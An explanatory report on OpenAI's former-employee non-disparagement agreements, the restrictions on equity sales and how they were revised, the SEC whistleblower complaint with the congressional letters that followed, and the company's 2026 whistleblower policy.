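Beth Barnes, a former employee who became head of research at the AI evaluation organisation METR, raised a similar problem in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries*. Her exit agreement required any change to be in writing and signed by both parties, but OpenAI had released her by email. The company also told her that it "does not intend to enforce" similar terms in other documents she had signed, which is weaker than giving up the right to enforce them.

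The former employees had some protection. Courts can sometimes hold a company to a promise that someone has reasonably relied on, even without a new contract, and a person who criticised OpenAI after receiving the email could have argued that they had relied on it. Barnes had also received legal advice that the original agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. Hilton thought enforcing one of the agreements would have looked extremely bad for the company.

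The wording of the emails also varied. Schlatter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, received an email that released him from the promises not to criticise or solicit, but not from the promise to keep the agreement secret. He wanted to announce his release, but doing so would reveal that the agreement existed, so he asked the human resources department for permission and received it. Employees who left later seem to have had less difficulty, because OpenAI told some of them that it did not intend to enforce the agreement at all.

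### Who was still bound

The secrecy clause made it hard for outsiders to check whether OpenAI had kept its word. *Non-Disparagement Canaries* gave an incomplete list of former staff and estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreement. Only five had publicly reported their release. To find out who else had been released, it invited anyone free of the agreement to say so, which would make the silence of the others more informative. It expressed particular concern about former employees who had gone on to evaluate AI systems or advise governments, since a secret promise not to criticise OpenAI would conflict with that work.

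The gap between 500 and five is poor evidence that OpenAI had left most people bound. The 500 were people who might have signed, and the five did not include anyone who had received the email and kept quiet about it. Piper wrote that about half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the release later told her OpenAI had freed them, and that many others had since confirmed the same. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email, except where the clause was mutual. People who had signed earlier did not reliably receive it, but could get released by writing to human resources.

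One of the post's writers replied that anyone still bound could not say so. Piper thought she would probably have heard from them anonymously, and pointed out that OpenAI would have gained little by secretly breaking a promise so many people were watching. Her account is the better evidence because it comes from people who had signed, though it doesn't cover everyone.

Hilton had signed one of the agreements and still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he commented. He believed the company had treated him like most former employees. He gave several reasons why so few of them had spoken: some were taking time to decide what to say, most did not want to associate themselves with a controversy, and most had no wish to disparage a former employer anyway. But he also mentioned remaining legal ambiguity and "additional avenues for retaliation", and was optimistic that OpenAI would soon remove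 them.

Barnes's experience suggests that people had reasons to stay silent besides the threat to their equity. She had sold all her units the year before, and was fairly sure it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take them back or stop her from selling. She thought confidentiality agreements, the informal power of AI companies and researchers' wish to appear neutral did more to discourage criticism.

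### Control over sales

None of the promises OpenAI made in May covered tender offers. Mowshowitz called the offers the company's "ace in the hole" because it could still punish critics by refusing to let them sell. He wrote that if he held the equity, he would sell at the next opportunity.

Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI's assurance to Vox about equal prices had left out what former employees had signed. An OpenAI spokesperson addressed the omission in June, saying that all eligible current and former employees had been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work or what they signed at departure", according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024).

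But former employees had less opportunity to sell, even at the same price. In at least two tender offers, current employees could sell up to $10 million of equity and former employees only $2 million, usually months later. OpenAI was aiming for roughly one offer a year. At a constant price, someone who had left with $10 million of units would have needed about five years to sell what a current employee could sell in one offer.

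Former employees who had joined competitors were excluded from the official offers and had to sell directly to OpenAI or to investors it had approved. The company said the law required it to give certain information to everyone in the same offer, and that it had previously disclosed unannounced details of its dealings with Microsoft. That is a reasonable argument for a separate process, but not for the lower limit on other former employees. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball", but that private companies generally have a lot of discretion over such sales.

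Later in June, OpenAI changed the rules in a document it shared through its equity software. The table is based on the earlier report and CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024).

| | Earlier practice | OpenAI's policy from June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on sales | $10 million for current staff and $2 million for former staff in at least two offers | The same for both |
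| Former staff at competitors | Outside the official offers | Treated like other former staff |
| Forced buy-back at "fair market value" | Allowed at the company's sole discretion | OpenAI will not enforce it and will revise the documents |
| More equity for sale than buyers want | No published rule | Current staff sell first |

Mowshowitz, like some former employees, feared that OpenAI could use the buy-back clause to take vested units at a fair market value of $0. That price would have been hard to defend in 2024, since employees had sold equity that February at an $86 billion company valuation. Still, OpenAI's promise not to enforce the clause addressed the threat more directly than its earlier reply that it had never bought anyone out at $0.

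In late May, one former employee had asked OpenAI whether it would exclude anybody from a tender offer "under any circumstances". The June policy set the same limit for all sellers, but OpenAI did not promise that everyone could sell. Earlier exit papers had also required anyone taking part in a sale to comply with all applicable company policies, "as determined by OpenAI", and CNBC did not report that the company had dropped this condition.

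The new rules applied to SoftBank's purchase that December. According to *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge* (Goldman, 2024), sellers had to have received their equity more than two years earlier, and each could sell up to $10 million. The founders of Anthropic seemed to qualify. But holders had $2 billion of eligible equity, and SoftBank was willing to buy only $1.6 billion. Current employees were guaranteed the right to sell the full $10 million, so if holders offered more than SoftBank would buy, former employees could be limited to as little as $2 million each, the same as under the old rules.

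Former employees also took part in later sales. Fortune (2025) reported in August that current and former employees with at least two years' service could join a sale that valued OpenAI at $500 billion. Allocations, an investment platform, cites Reuters in reporting that more than 600 current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion in shares in October 2025, with a limit of $30 million each.

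OpenAI also relaxed its restriction on donating equity. Barnes wrote that OpenAI had not allowed her to donate hers, and the June 2024 policy had not addressed donations. Field later reported in *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change* that both current and former employees could give equity to charity.

### The complaint to the SEC and the senators' questions

In the summer of 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained about the agreements to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Their law firm, KKC, publicised the complaint on 13 July in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). In *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (2024), their lawyer called the agreements clear violations of the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal law that protects people who report securities violations.

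In a letter to Altman, two members of Congress listed the whistleblowers' main allegations (Warren and Trahan, 2024): the nondisparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, employees needed OpenAI's consent to give confidential information to federal authorities, and they had to give up rewards intended for whistleblowers. The 2024 exit agreement partly fits these allegations, since its ban on criticism had no stated exception for the SEC. OpenAI's best defence would have been that employees kept the right to file charges with government agencies.

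On 22 July, five senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would stop enforcing permanent nondisparagement agreements and remove other provisions that could penalise critics, "such as the ability to prevent employees from selling their equity" (U.S. Senate, 2024). Kwon replied on 31 July. NDTV reported that he pledged not to enforce the nondisparagement agreements, again with an exception for mutual ones. On sales, he repeated that OpenAI had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so, which did not answer the senators' question. The omission is odd, because OpenAI had improved its rules on sales only a month earlier and could have cited the change.

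The next day, Senator Chuck Grassley asked for copies of the revised agreements. Grassley (2024) also asked how many requests OpenAI had received from employees to disclose information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023. His staff had already requested records twice in July, but OpenAI had not supplied them by the time The Washington Post (2024) reported on his letter.

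Altman responded on X that in May the company had "voided" both the nondisparagement terms and the provisions that let it cancel vested equity. This went further than OpenAI's message to former employees, in which it had promised not to cancel units but had not said it was giving up the power to do so. A spokesperson told The Washington Post that OpenAI had voided the nondisparagement provisions for "all current and former employees", without mentioning the exception for mutual clauses that Kwon had restated a day earlier.

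Kwon had told the senators that OpenAI sent a second notice and updated its documents in July. Warren and Trahan asked for copies of both. They also asked whether the employee handbook, in which OpenAI now promised not to retaliate, would override an employee's contract if the two conflicted.

### Terms in 2026

The Information reported, in an article about OpenAI's new whistleblower policy, that the requirement to sign a nondisparagement agreement to keep vested equity "has since been removed". The policy, which OpenAI (2026) issued in January, bars retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith and allows them to report to outside authorities without telling the company first.

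The policy gives less protection to former employees who want to criticise OpenAI in public. It applies to employees, interns, contractors and others providing services to the company, but to former employees only where European Union whistleblower law requires it. It lists regulators, law enforcement agencies and legislatures as outside authorities, but not journalists. Its definition of retaliation covers "any adverse action", which could include exclusion from a share sale, but its examples concern dismissal, demotion and treatment at work. OpenAI (2026) added in the accompanying announcement that confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, subject to their right to make protected disclosures.

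Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026, wrote on X within a day of announcing his departure that the leading AI companies were overvalued, and advised former colleagues to sell if they could. He told Roytburg (2026), in *I’m just stuck*, that he had about $700,000 of equity but could not legally sell it until OpenAI had listed on the stock market and the lockup, a period after a listing when insiders may not sell, had ended. He had worked there for eight months, so he would not have met the two-year condition for the 2025 sale. He nevertheless described his equity as vested, so his terms differed from the 2023 schedule, under which nothing vested in the first year.
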